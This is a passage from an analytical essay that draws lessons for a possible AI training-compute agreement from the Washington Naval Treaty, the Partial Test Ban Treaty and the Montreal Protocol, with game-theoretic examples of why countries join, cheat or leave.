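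Japan therefore met its participation condition even though the limits favoured its rivals. Katō Tomosaburō, the naval minister who led its delegation, saw that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His chief naval aide drew the opposite conclusion from America's industrial strength, believing that war was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. Someone who expects an agreement to end in war places little value on its later years, so the aide was reasoning like a developer with a low discount factor.

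Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of a rival's strength to win in the Western Pacific. After a dispute that held up the conference, Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for a clause against new fortifications, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog. The United States gave up its right to fortify Guam, which left Pearl Harbor, 3,000 miles away, as its fleet's nearest secure base, according to Weapons and Warfare. The clause was a side payment in kind that made a smaller Japanese fleet more useful near home, and Japan would lose that benefit if the treaty ended.

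The American decision is evidence that a likely winner will sometimes accept limits. The United States could have won a race but was unwilling to pay for one, and some senators were pressing for disarmament. But the treaty also preserved the American lead over Japan, so it is much weaker evidence that a leader would accept a rule that erased its lead.

### Building what the treaty did not count

The treaty had no inspectors, but it hardly needed them for battleships. Battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch, so a rival had plenty of time to respond (a long "response window", in Gan's terms).

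Navies kept competing in ships the treaty didn't cap. It set no limit on the number of smaller warships, and navies competed in cruisers just below the size of a capital ship. Aircraft carriers of less than 10,000 tons didn't count towards the limits either, and Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to exploit this. In 1930 the three largest navies agreed in London to limit their smaller ships too. They also agreed not to start building replacement capital ships before 1937, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

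Nuclear testing shifted in a similar way after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They kept testing underground, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from about 37,000 in 1965 to more than 60,000 in the late 1980s. But the shift removed much of the harm, because contained underground tests release very little of the fallout that had alarmed people. Likewise, whether a shift from training compute to inference would defeat a training cap depends on whether the extra inference is as dangerous as the training it replaces.

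The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked without France and China, which tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain still complied with it. The French and Chinese tests did harm but didn't make the members' restraint worthless.

### Japan's departure

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. By then it had seized Manchuria, and the moderates who had accepted the ratio had lost influence. At talks in London a year later, it demanded the same upper limit for every navy and walked out when Britain and the United States refused. The treaty that followed in 1936 names only the United States, France and Britain as its parties, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

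Here the weaker party demanded the uniform rule. An equal ceiling would have erased the American and British lead, just as a low compute cap would erase the lead of the developer with the most chips. Japan's departure also fits Gan's finding that a country with the smaller share is hardest to hold to an agreement that freezes everyone's position.

Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty fits models of secret cheating less well. Japan announced that it was leaving and waited for the treaty to expire, so monitoring could not have stopped it. The test-ban treaty also lets a country leave openly if it decides that its supreme national interests are at risk. To prevent an open exit, the other parties have to make membership worth more to that country than freedom from the limits.

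### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol did this better than either of the other treaties. It covers chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The OECD notes that these chemicals do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever they are emitted. The harms therefore add up, as they do for X, Y and Z.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models harms of this kind as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Barrett proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement, one they have reason to keep without an outside enforcer. Depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three countries or as many as 200.

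The b, c, n model shows why the number of countries that stay in a pact can vary so much. Suppose ten countries use a chemical, and each one's use does a harm of 1 to all ten. If using it earns each country 2.5, a pact to stop using it benefits its members once three have joined. If all ten join, each is 7.5 better off than with no pact. But any country could gain 1.5 by leaving, expecting the others to continue because the pact still benefits them. Countries would keep leaving until only three remained. If using the chemical earns each country 9.5 instead, a pact benefits its members only if all ten join. All ten then stay because the pact would end if any of them left, but each is only 0.5 better off than with no pact.

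X faces the same temptation, because it gets 0 if it joins the ban and 7 if it stays out while Y and Z comply. A treaty therefore has to enforce participation as well as compliance, as Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

The Montreal Protocol required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members and exports to them, according to a summary on Alibris of a study of these trade measures. Suppose country X would gain 7 by staying out, and its trade with Y and with Z is worth 4 each. If both cut off trade, X would lose 8 by staying out, so it joins. If only one did, X would lose 4 and stay out. Each country that joins therefore increases what the others lose by staying out.

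The protocol also paid poorer countries to comply and gave them ten more years to do so. Payments and trade measures can succeed together where each would fail alone. If X's private gain were 15, it would gain 11 by staying out. Y and Z would gain only 8 between them from its joining, so they couldn't pay it enough. Losing 8 in trade wouldn't make X join either, but it would cut X's gain from staying out to 3, which Y and Z could easily pay.

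India followed this pattern. It had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and initially refused to join the Montreal Protocol. It signed in 1992, when its potential market was shrinking as other countries joined and it had been promised money to help phase out CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India rejected the test ban four years later, when nobody offered it comparable compensation and it had much less to lose by staying out.

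By 2000 the Montreal Protocol had 170 members, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000). It has done more to cut greenhouse gases than the Kyoto Protocol, according to the introduction to *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009), which credits credible sanctions and a clear, tangible goal. Cheating still occurred. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect the problem without entering a factory because they took their measurements from the open air.

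Trade measures may be harder to use elsewhere. Barrett warns that restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, partly because the countries that impose them also lose trade. For AI, chips are the obvious thing to withhold, but a government that already denies a rival its best chips has less left to withhold if that rival refuses to join.

Special terms for some members can also last longer than they are needed. Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, expects such terms to attract members but reduce what a treaty achieves, because countries with exemptions lobby to keep them. The Montreal Protocol limited this danger by giving poorer countries later deadlines instead of permanent exemptions.

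### Why such agreements are rare

These treaties are well known partly because rivals managed to conclude them, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed. Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare in history and attribute this to the risks of inspection. Even agreements that rivals reach may not last. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

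Good compliance can also be misleading. Castro cites George Downs and colleagues' argument that members comply with many treaties because they have to make only small changes in policy, leaving little reason to cheat. That fits the five established nuclear powers, which had finished most of their testing, but not the Washington treaty, under which navies scrapped ships they could have used. Castro also cites James Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder, and are less likely to agree, when they have more to gain from cooperation.

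All three treaties were easier to verify than an AI agreement would be. Outsiders could see battleships, detect underground explosions and measure CFCs in the air without learning many other secrets. They can also see a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing.

The parties to these treaties were states, which then made their companies obey. Many frontier AI developers are companies, which can't sign a treaty and may break antitrust law if they make their own pact. Once the ban on CFCs had created a market for substitutes, chemical companies could sell those instead, but a developer that gives up larger training runs may have nothing as good to sell.

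Governments also had firmer evidence of the harm. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol, and the OECD counts close use of scientific advice among the treaty's innovations. AI researchers still disagree about whether their technology threatens humanity.

AI methods change faster than warships did. A limit on battleship tonnage still restrained navies after ten years, but better algorithms could undo a tenfold cut in training compute in about two years. The OECD credits the Montreal Protocol with a procedure for tightening its controls over time, and an AI agreement would need a much faster one.
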